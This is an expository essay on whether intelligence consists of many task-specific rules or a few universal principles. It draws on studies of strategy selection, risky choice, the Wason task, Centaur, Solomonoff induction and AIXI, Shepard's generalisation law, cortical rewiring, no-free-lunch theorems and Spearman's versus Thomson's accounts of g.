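Learning which strategy pays best on average isn't enough if the best strategy changes from one problem to the next. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) suggest that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do on the problem in front of them. They should choose the strategy with the highest value of computation:

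VOC(s, problem) = E[U − γT]

Here U is the utility of the outcome that strategy s leads to, T is the time it takes, γ is the value of a unit of time, and E is the expected value. Suppose a quick heuristic is right 75% of the time and takes 2 seconds, while weighing all the cues is right 85% of the time and takes 12 seconds. If a second is worth 0.2 pence and a right answer earns 10 pence, the heuristic is worth 7.5 − 0.4 = 7.1 pence and weighing is worth 8.5 − 2.4 = 6.1 pence. If a right answer earns £1 instead, weighing is better, at 82.6 pence to the heuristic's 74.6.

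You can't know these numbers for a new problem without trying the strategies, which would defeat the purpose of choosing between them. Lieder and Griffiths therefore propose that people estimate the numbers with a weighted sum of features they can easily see, such as the number of options. The gate then takes cues about the problem as its input, much as in the café example.

They tested this by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for lists that are short or nearly in order, while merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. Cocktail sort was faster on most of the training lists, so anyone who had learned only which method was faster on average would have kept using it. But people chose merge sort for 82% of long, nearly reversed lists and only 30% of long, nearly sorted ones. Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often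 when it was better. In simulations of the new model, 70.5% of simulated participants did the same, while Rieskamp and Otto's theory wrongly predicted that people would not adapt their choice to the type of list.

The value of computation is a good candidate for a universal principle, since the same formula applies to sorting, shopping and arithmetic. But like harmony or log odds, it contains almost no knowledge about any particular task. People had to learn from practice, for example, which lists suit merge sort.

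### One theory of risky choice or several?

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared fixed and flexible rules in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected people's choices in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. Each problem offered two gambles with known payoffs and probabilities, and each participant received the result of one gamble they had chosen.

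The simplest theory is that people choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which you get by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff x with its subjective value u(x), since a second $100 may matter less to you than the first. Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a subjective weight π(p), because people often give unlikely events too much weight:

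V = Σᵢ u(xᵢ) π(pᵢ)

Earlier theorists had chosen the shapes of u and π by hand. Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks to find the best shapes, and then tested each theory on problems that it had not seen in training. They also trained an unconstrained network, which could use any information about both gambles in any way. Accuracy here is how often a model predicted the gamble that most people preferred:

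| Model | What it can vary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | one utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | one utility function and one probability weighting | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | two of each, mixed according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | anything | 84.81% |

The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble, which neither classic theory allows. The mixture of theories does this by combining two utility functions and two probability weightings. One utility function treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One weighting takes probabilities at face value, and the other exaggerates low ones. Two small gating networks take both gambles as input and set the mix of utility functions and the mix of weightings. If every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome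 of the other, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people will choose the worse gamble.

For example, suppose you can take $4 for certain or toss a coin to win $20 or lose $10. If you treat gains and losses alike, the toss is worth 10 − 5 = $5, so you take it. If you count losses double, the toss is worth 10 − 10 = $0, so you take the $4. If the function that doubles losses gets a share g of the weight and the other function gets the rest, the toss is worth 5 − 5g dollars, so you take the $4 once g is above 20%. In the fitted model, the best predictors of this share were the largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs varied.

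This is good evidence that context changes how people evaluate risks, and Peterson and colleagues replicated the main findings with 1,000 new problems. But the mixture beats the best single version of prospect theory by less than two percentage points. It also has only a handful of parts, and each utility function can apply to any gamble, so it is very different from Minsky's hundreds of small processes. The accuracy figures also describe groups, and a group could look like a mixture because its members use different rules. The model did predict individuals somewhat better than a standard version of prospect theory, with a mean squared error of 0.058 compared with 0.063.

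Which theory looked best depended on the amount of data. With as little data as in earlier experiments, theories designed by people tended to do better than the learned ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may be simple partly because psychologists have had so little data. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for choices that depend on what another player does. A neural network predicted over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games better than the leading theories did.

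### How one principle can look like many rules

Tallying, take-the-best and regression look like three separate tools, but Parpart and colleagues showed that they can all be special cases of Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which describes what it expects before seeing any data, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. One of their models builds on ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w that minimise:

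Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + θ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here xᵢ holds the cues for comparison i, and yᵢ is the right answer. The first sum measures how badly the weights fit past cases. The second penalises large weights, and θ sets the strength of the penalty, which corresponds to the strength of the prior. When θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero, but only their relative sizes matter for a choice between two options. Parpart and colleagues proved that if you already know which direction each cue points in, the weights become equal in the limit, so regression becomes tallying.

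As a simplified example, suppose you are predicting a football match between Germany and England, and past results suggest weights of 5 for league position and 2 each for home advantage and recent goals. League position favours Germany and the other two cues favour England, so you predict Germany, by 5 to 4. With a stronger prior that the cues are about equally useful, you might move each weight halfway towards their average of 3, giving 4, 2.5 and 2.5. You would then predict England, by 5 to 4. You used the same procedure both times and changed only one number, the strength of the prior, but somebody watching might conclude that you had switched from trusting the best cue to counting cues.

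Take-the-best is harder to derive from a Bayesian model. Parpart and colleagues used a second model, whose prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap, and added a rule that the model acts only on its strongest output. With a different final rule, the same model becomes tallying. So the unification holds, but part of take-the-best comes from the added rule rather than the prior.

Both models did best with a prior of intermediate strength in all 20 of the data sets that researchers had used to show the advantages of heuristics. Heuristics can still beat regression, as Gigerenzer found, but using all the information cautiously works better than either ignoring some of it or trusting it completely. However, a person would still have to find the right strength for the prior, which differs between environments. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses intermediate priors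 or uses heuristics to approximate them with less computation.

### Are there modules for particular problems?

The toolbox idea also has an evolutionary version. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argue that natural selection gave people many specialised mechanisms, each for a problem their ancestors often faced. This is the massive modularity thesis, which Sperber also defends. The best-known evidence for it comes from a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

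Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose E and 4. But if the cards stand for people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, about three-quarters of people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage person.

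Familiarity could explain this difference, so Cosmides made up unfamiliar rules, such as one that lets a man eat cassava root only if he has a tattoo on his face. Most people solved the puzzle when the story made cassava a privilege that men had to earn, but few did when the same rule described where people lived and what they ate. When Cosmides swapped the two halves of the rule, most people still looked for men who ate cassava without a tattoo, even though the logically correct cards were now different. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

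One problem is that people also do well with safety rules that don't involve cheating, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a second mechanism, for avoiding hazards. One patient with brain damage reasoned normally about safety rules but did much worse with social exchanges. This is useful evidence that the two abilities can be separate, but it comes from a single patient and doesn't show that evolution rather than experience separated them. Adding a mechanism for each new result also makes the theory harder to refute, as with Sodium's very large bags of heuristics.

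Fodor objected that the two versions of the puzzle are different tasks. In the bar version, you assume the rule holds and look for people who break it, while in the version with letters and numbers, you have to find out whether the rule is true. People might therefore do better in the bar version because the question is easier, rather than because they have a special mechanism for detecting cheats.

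Sperber also rejects this evidence, although he accepts massive modularity. In 1995, he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that people choose the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the rule. They got many people to solve versions that had nothing to do with cheating by making the rule-breaking combination easy to think of and worth looking for. On this account, general processes of understanding explain the results, so the puzzle can't show that people have a cheat detector.

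The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defend the usual "wrong" answer with a single Bayesian principle: choose the cards you expect to be most informative. Suppose you want to know whether a certain mushroom makes people ill. You would learn more by asking people who ate it and people who are ill than by asking healthy people, since almost none of them will have eaten it. If people likewise assume that vowels and even numbers are rare, choosing E and 4 is reasonable. The puzzle therefore shows that content strongly affects reasoning, but it is weak evidence that each kind of content has its own module.

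### Can one model fit all the experiments?

Most theories in psychology cover one kind of task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by a team led by Marcel Binz, introduces Centaur, a model meant to cover nearly all kinds. The team described 160 experiments in plain language and trained an existing language model to predict what each participant would do next, using more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the experiments range from risk-taking and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas.

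Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical reply, accepts this figure and values the data set, but argues that predicting what people will do is different from explaining how they do it. A model that worked like a human mind should also have trouble where people do, but sceptical cognitive scientists pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and react at superhuman speed (Science, 2025).

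Centaur's good fit to 160 experiments is limited evidence in the dispute about rules and principles, because a single network could contain a separate set of rules for each kind of experiment. Tests on unfamiliar experiments are more useful. Binz and colleagues tried Centaur on a well-known decision task after replacing its story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and it still predicted people's choices well. This is evidence against the narrowest rules, those tied to the wording of a particular story, but Centaur could still be using a rule that works only for decision tasks with that structure.

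The team also used Centaur to look for a simpler explanation of how people choose between two products that several experts have rated. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break ties, which is tallying with take-the-best as a backup. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In some of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two heuristics, and this short formula predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

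## What is the case for a few universal principles?

One Bayesian procedure can imitate several of Gigerenzer's heuristics, but somebody has to choose its cues and set the strength of its prior. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a method that leaves almost nothing to choose. It considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. Some people who think intelligence rests on a few principles treat this method as the ideal that real minds approximate. Other arguments for the same view are based on regularities in how animals generalise, the similar structure across the brain's cortex, and the success of general methods in AI.

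### Ideal prediction

Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit in a string x, which could encode anything you have observed so far. It first gives x a weight:

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. A program's weight, 2^(−ℓ(p)), is the chance that ℓ(p) coin tosses produce that program, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), where x0 is x followed by a 0.

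Suppose you have seen 010101, and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 13-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9, or about 89%. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits. Infinitely many programs actually fit any string, but the long ones contribute very little.

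*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states a strong guarantee for the method on sequences that a program generates without randomness. The number of wrong predictions can't exceed the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence, the method will make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it keeps predicting. Program lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes this limit only by a constant.

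Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI extends the method from predicting to acting. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until its last cycle, m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing an action in one line:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum applies Solomonoff's weighting to every program q that could be the agent's environment and fits everything that has happened so far. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The alternating "max" and Σ signs mean that the agent picks the best action at each step and averages over what might happen next, up to cycle m.

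For example, suppose AIXI has one button press left, and only two programs fit its history. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives 1 point and the right button gives nothing. In the 11-bit program, the right button gives 3 points and the left gives nothing. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The left button therefore has an expected reward of 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.67 points, and the right button 1/3 × 3 = 1 point. AIXI presses the right button, even though it will probably get nothing.

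Hutter argues that most traits of intelligence, including creativity and logical reasoning, should emerge from this one-line formula, much as the short formula z → z² + c generates endlessly detailed fractals. He admits most of these claims still need proof, and he expects models of human intelligence to be messy.

### What is inside the one-line principle?

AIXI's definition is short, but it defines a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses. This mixture has the same form as the sum in the café example. Each program supports some prediction, its weight depends on its length, and its gate is 1 if the program fits the evidence so far and 0 if it doesn't. But every program has to account for the whole history, while a heuristic only has to be useful in some situations.

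Nobody can compute this mixture exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print the string you have seen, and no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever print anything more. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter describes a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. Its computing time grows as t × 2ˡ. With l = 100, about the length of a dozen typed characters, 2ˡ is more than 10³⁰.

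Any practical system therefore has to approximate the ideal, and the formula doesn't determine how a good approximation works inside. It could be a compact procedure or a large collection of narrow predictors. *The New AI* suggests that one feasible version would add up the weighted predictions of 1,000 commercial stock-market programs. An approximation of AIXI that Hutter describes learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. It combined a search through possible futures with a data-compression method that averages the predictions of a huge number of simple models.

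AIXI also depends on the choice of programming language in a way that Solomonoff's predictor doesn't. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples in which a bad choice makes AIXI misbehave drastically. If the shortest programs in a language describe worlds where any departure from a fixed routine ends all future rewards, AIXI would stick to the routine and never find out that this assumption was wrong. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. So a universal principle for prediction doesn't automatically provide one for action, and an agent may need some sensible assumptions from the start.

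### Shepard's law of generalisation

A universal principle could also show up as a law of behaviour, whatever the machinery behind it. The psychologist Roger Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed such a law for how far people and animals extend what they learn from one thing to another:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the psychological distance between two things, g is the probability that you treat them alike, and k sets how fast g falls as d grows. If k is 0.5, g is about 61% at a distance of 1, 37% at 2 and 22% at 3. Each extra unit of distance reduces g by the same proportion.

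Shepard and Kannappan's *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* summarises the assumption about the world from which Shepard derived the law. Suppose you eat a mushroom and it makes you ill. It belongs to a poisonous kind that covers a region in the space of possible mushrooms, but you don't know the region's size or where its edges are. You have to estimate the chance that a new mushroom falls in the same region.

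The region might span a single dimension, such as colour. If it is s units long and could lie anywhere that includes the first mushroom, the chance that it also includes one at distance d is 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is larger than s. If s is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8, the chances at a distance of 1 are 50%, 75% and 87.5%, which average 71%. The average falls to 42% at a distance of 2 and 17% at a distance of 4. Each size gives a straight line, but their average is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out. Shepard found that almost any reasonable assumption about sizes gives a roughly exponential curve, and that the assumption that builds in the least information gives an exactly exponential one.

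To test the law, researchers need to measure psychological distance. They usually ask people to compare many pairs of items, or record how often people confuse them, and then place the items on a map with more similar ones closer together. The map guarantees that similarity falls with distance, but not that it falls exponentially. Shepard found the exponential shape for colours, speech sounds and Morse code signals, and some of the colour data came from pigeons. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports the same shape for bees that had learned to find a reward at a certain distance and direction from a landmark.

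Most of this evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) analysed 605,019 judgments about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some people rated how similar two pictures were. Others judged how likely one item was to have a made-up enzyme if another had it. An exponential curve fitted the answers much better than a straight line, and a far more flexible curve did hardly any better. But a quadratic curve did about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that the curve flattens with distance than that it is exactly exponential. Distance explained 85% of the variation in similarity ratings for animals, but only 20% of the variation in answers to the enzyme question for vegetables, on which people disagreed widely.

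### Exceptions to Shepard's law

When things are easy to confuse, the curve is often Gaussian, flat near the centre before it falls. Nosofsky (1988), in *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, discusses the possible explanation that noise in perception blurs an exponential curve. Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, note that other researchers had found Gaussian curves at least as common as exponential ones. They showed that a single process can produce both. In their model, activity spreads along a row of units, forming a roughly exponential peak while the stimulus is present, which relaxes into a Gaussian one after the stimulus disappears.

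People also generalise by explicit rules. If a dark grey square leads to a reward and a lighter one doesn't, you may conclude that darker is better and expect the most from a black square you have never seen. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* reports a fear-learning experiment in which 59 people followed a rule of this kind, based on size, while 33 generalised by similarity. Shepard's law doesn't strictly cover such cases, because it describes generalising from one example, and Shepard expected training with contrasting examples to change the curve.

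*Is Generalization General?* (Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch, 2026) compared learning that a stimulus leads to an outcome with learning that it belongs to a category. The stimuli were grey squares that represented minerals. When both tasks used the same test questions, the generalisation curves were largely similar, although a second experiment found some differences. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Hendrickson and colleagues, in which seeing more examples of a category made people generalise less widely if it was the only category, but more widely if there were two. The law holds over a wide range of species and materials, but the task can change how people generalise.

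Frank (2018) argues in *The Price equation program* that the exponential shape needs no theory of natural kinds. The zero point on any reasonable scale of perception is arbitrary, so shifting the scale shouldn't change the pattern. An exponential curve meets this condition because each extra unit of distance has the same proportional effect. If Frank is right, the law reflects how we measure perception more than how minds work.

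The law is compatible with many small parts, even on Shepard's own account. Shepard and Kannappan built a network in which each hidden unit stands for one possible region. After the network learns about one stimulus, its response to another depends on how many of these units the two stimuli share, and the sum of the units' contributions falls off exponentially with distance. The law also takes the distances as given. You can use it to work out how to treat a mushroom that is 2 units away, but you need knowledge of mushrooms to decide that colour matters more than the time of day you picked it.

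### Does the whole cortex use one algorithm?

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of its areas perform the same basic operation. The areas have similar layers and cell types, and small columns of connected neurons repeat across the sheet. On this view, visual cortex deals with vision mainly because it receives signals from the eyes.

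Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this idea in newborn ferrets. They removed the usual targets of the nerves from the eyes and cut the connection from the ears to the relay station for auditory cortex. Nerves from the eyes then grew into that relay station, which passed visual signals on to auditory cortex. When the ferrets were adults, many neurons in auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, and neurons that responded to similar angles lay close together, as they do in visual cortex.

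The ferrets could also use these signals. In a later experiment, the team rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. During training, they showed the lights only to the normal side. When the rewired side first received a light, the ferrets mostly went to the light spout rather than the sound spout. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals no longer responded to lights on that side.

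The ferret rewiring experiment is good evidence that input does much to shape what a piece of cortex does, and it agrees with the finding that the visual cortex of blind people can process braille. But the rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and their map of angles was less orderly. The experiment also used newborn animals and exchanged one sense for another, so it doesn't show whether the areas for planning or language work in the same way.

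The cortex isn't entirely uniform. In monkeys and people, the main visual area has about twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as most other areas, and the main motor area lacks a clear version of the layer that receives most of the input in sensory areas. Some of the layout is inborn. In mice without the gene Emx2, the visual area is smaller and areas further forward are larger, even before the animals have seen anything. Much of the brain is also outside the cortex, including the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons.

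Specialised regions don't have to be inborn. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see any faces, and the monkeys developed regions for hands but not the usual ones for faces. This fits the "universally adaptable" kind of mind, in which one general process develops specialised skills as they are needed. The experiment doesn't show how many separate rules an adult cortex ends up with.

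### The Bitter Lesson

In the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually overtook these programs. In chess, the winning method was massive search. In speech recognition, statistical learning beat methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

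*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) extends this history of computer vision. Early systems looked for hand-designed features. Networks that had little built in beyond the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image did much better. Networks with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced them.

This record is evidence against trying to build intelligence by writing down its rules one at a time, as the Cyc project did, but not against the idea that a trained system contains a great many rules. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises building in only the general methods that can find this complexity.

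The lesson is also about the long run, when data and computing power are plentiful. When data is scarce, models with built-in assumptions can still perform better, as psychologists' theories of risky choice tended to do in Peterson and colleagues' smaller samples.

### Is there no free lunch?

A well-known family of theorems seems to rule out universal learners. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a version for yes-or-no problems. If you average over all possible problems, weighting each equally, every learner, including a sophisticated network, gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right, the same as flipping a coin.

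The proof is by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and you have seen the right output for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit what you have seen. For any new input, each possible output comes from the same number of these functions, k^(n−m−1).

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. You learn that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and you have to guess where 0 goes. Most people would say 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible outputs. One of them, the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19, sends 0 to 9.

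Choosing a learner that has worked well before doesn't solve the problem, because predicting which learner will work next is also a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. Evolution has the same limitation. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute a random function and die when they get an input wrong. Those that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, unless some functions were more common than others in the first generation.

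The no-free-lunch theorem proves that no learner beats chance without some assumption about which problems are likely. It doesn't prove that each subject needs its own learner. It also doesn't support the many-rules view, because a set of heuristics with an excellent method for choosing among them still gets 50% when averaged over all possible problems.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) responds to the theorem by arguing that real-world problems are very different from a uniform draw from all possible problems. Almost all possible problems are pure noise. If you pick a long string of bits at random, the chance that any program can shorten it by 21 bits or more is less than one in a million. Real data sets are far more compressible than this. The single assumption that simpler patterns are more likely could therefore help in many subjects.

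Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether neural networks have this preference for simplicity. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the resulting "images" to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the right labels even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. In another test, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even an untrained language model with random weights tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

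This is a good answer to the claim that the theorem makes general learners impossible. It is weaker support for the idea that a few principles are enough, because compressible data can still have a very long description. If you compress a terabyte of text to a tenth of its size, you have found a lot of structure, but 100 gigabytes remain. Some of that is noise, and some may be facts and local rules that don't follow from anything simpler.

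Simplicity also depends on what you already know. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but its title is enough to specify the text for someone who has memorised the play. They therefore change Solomonoff's method to favour programs that are short given all the information already available. They prove that another predictor can beat this version only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data. This gives the principle a firmer basis, but an expert's available information may include thousands of facts and rules of thumb, and the principle uses all of them.

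### Is the world built from small parts?

Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) make a more specific proposal in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*. They want to find laws of intelligence comparable to those of physics. Their main candidate is sparse compositionality, the idea that the functions worth learning consist of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs.

Suppose a function has eight inputs, each with ten possible values. A complete table of its answers has 10⁸, or 100 million, entries. But say the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines those four results in pairs, and then combines the last two. If each intermediate result also has ten possible values, you need only seven tables of 100 entries each, or 700 entries in all. A learner that looks for this kind of structure needs far fewer examples, and a network with many layers can represent it naturally.

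Poggio and Gabrieli use mathematical results about computation to explain that any function a computer can calculate efficiently must have a structure of this kind. These results don't guarantee that a simple training procedure will find the structure. For that, Poggio and Gabrieli need a second principle, genericity, which is roughly the idea that real problems contain simple signals that can guide learning from the start. They describe this principle as more of a conjecture.

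If sparse compositionality is right, it explains why one kind of network can learn so many different things. But it is so general that it also covers a bag of heuristics. A program with a million separate rules, each checking a few inputs and adding a little to a running total, consists entirely of small functions with few inputs. The principle would support the universal view more strongly if the same small functions appeared in many different tasks. Poggio and Gabrieli say only that the parts are potentially reusable.

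## Does a general factor in test scores show a single underlying ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as we would expect if a single ability lay behind most of intelligence. *Pathfinder*, a paper that introduces a short intelligence test, cites an analysis of more than 460 data sets in which scores on different kinds of test had an average correlation of about 0.30. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall perfectly together and 0 when they have no linear relationship, so 0.30 is a modest link. But nearly all the correlations between mental tests are positive, even between tests as different as vocabulary and spatial puzzles.

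### Spearman's general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904. He concluded, in words quoted in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, that "all branches of intellectual activity have in common one fundamental function". In his model, a person's score on test 1 is the sum of two parts:

score₁ = ℓ₁g + s₁

Here g is the person's general ability, s₁ is an ability that only this test needs, and the loading ℓ₁ is how strongly the test depends on g. If the specific abilities are unrelated, two tests have only g in common. With scores on a standard scale, their correlation is then the product of their loadings:

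r₁₂ = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂

For example, four tests with loadings of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would have these correlations:

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Test 2 | | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.72 |

The rows are proportional. Test 1's correlations with tests 3 and 4 are both five-sevenths of test 2's. Spearman checked for this with the tetrad difference, r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃, which is zero when the rows are proportional. Here it is 0.40 × 0.63 − 0.45 × 0.56 = 0. His early data came close to this pattern, and he took that as evidence for g.

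One factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021). This percentage mostly restates the correlations between the tests, so it adds little further evidence for a general ability. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the share of variation that the main dimension explains is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. For ten tests with correlations of 0.30, that share is 37%, whatever caused the correlations.

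Any set of positively correlated measurements has a general factor in the statistical sense. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that cars' price, engine size, weight and length all tend to rise together, so the main factor is roughly how big a car is. Shalizi also generated random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor explained an average of 47% of the variance.

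### Thomson's dice

The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) that Spearman's pattern could appear without any general ability. He used dice to imitate a class of 36 boys taking ten tests. Each test score was the total of a particular set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. Two of the tests, for instance, used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, which gives an expected correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24.

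Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice and applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor to the resulting scores. The scores met it, so anyone who didn't know where they came from would have concluded that a general factor had produced them. Thomson claimed only to have shown that this evidence couldn't establish general ability, not to have disproved it.

Thomson had arranged the overlaps between the tests carefully, so Spearman could object that real minds were unlikely to be arranged that way. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson (1951) leaves the overlaps to chance. Suppose the mind has a pool of N small elements, which Thomson calls bonds and which might be connections between nerve cells, habits or pieces of knowledge. The bonds vary from person to person independently of one another, all with the same variance, which we can set to 1. Each test draws a random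 sample of bonds from the pool, and your score is the sum of your values for the bonds in that sample.

If test 1 uses a share p₁ of the pool, it contains p₁N elements, so its scores have a variance of p₁N. Likewise, test 2 has a variance of p₂N. Since each test picks its elements at random, they should have about p₁ × p₂ × N elements in common, and this number is also their covariance, the amount of variation they share. To get the correlation, you divide the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances:

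r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If there are 10,000 elements and two tests use 25% and 49% of them, the tests contain 2,500 and 4,900 elements and share about 1,225. Their correlation is 1,225 / √(2,500 × 4,900) = 1,225 / 3,500 = 0.35, the same as √(0.25 × 0.49).

This is also the correlation between tests 1 and 2 in Spearman's table. The rest of the table follows if tests 3 and 4 use 64% and 81% of the pool. The correlations match because √(p₁p₂) equals √p₁ × √p₂, so the square root of each test's share takes the place of its loading on g. The tetrad differences are therefore zero on average, and with a pool of thousands of elements they stay close to zero in practice.

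Shalizi simulated a version of this model with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 people. One factor explained 48% of the variance in scores, and the scores passed a standard statistical test for having only one common factor. In a thousand repeats with new random samples of abilities, the factor explained 29% on average.

### Is Thomson's pool just g in pieces?

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson only divided general ability into pieces, since any element can raise the score on any test. This argument has some merit. In Thomson's model, a test that uses a share p of the elements has a correlation of √p with the total of all the elements. This correlation equals the test's loading on the general factor, so the factor estimates a real quantity, the combined strength of all of a person's elements.

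But a general factor could summarise test scores without causing them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares thermometers with economic indexes. The readings of several cheap thermometers roughly agree because the temperature causes them all. An economic index summarises many measurements but doesn't cause any of them.

In Spearman's model, therefore, raising g would improve scores on every test in proportion to its loading on g, while in Thomson's, strengthening one of the 10,000 elements would slightly improve scores on only the tests that use it. Correlations between people's scores can't settle which model is right. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), which shows how to fit Thomson's model to test results, calls the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they describe very different brains.

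Real test scores don't quite fit either model in its simplest form. Shalizi notes that widely used intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that Thomson's model easily passes. For example, scores on verbal tests tend to correlate with each other more strongly than g alone would predict. To account for this, Spearman's successors added narrower factors below g, and Thomson allowed similar tests to draw on the same part of the pool.

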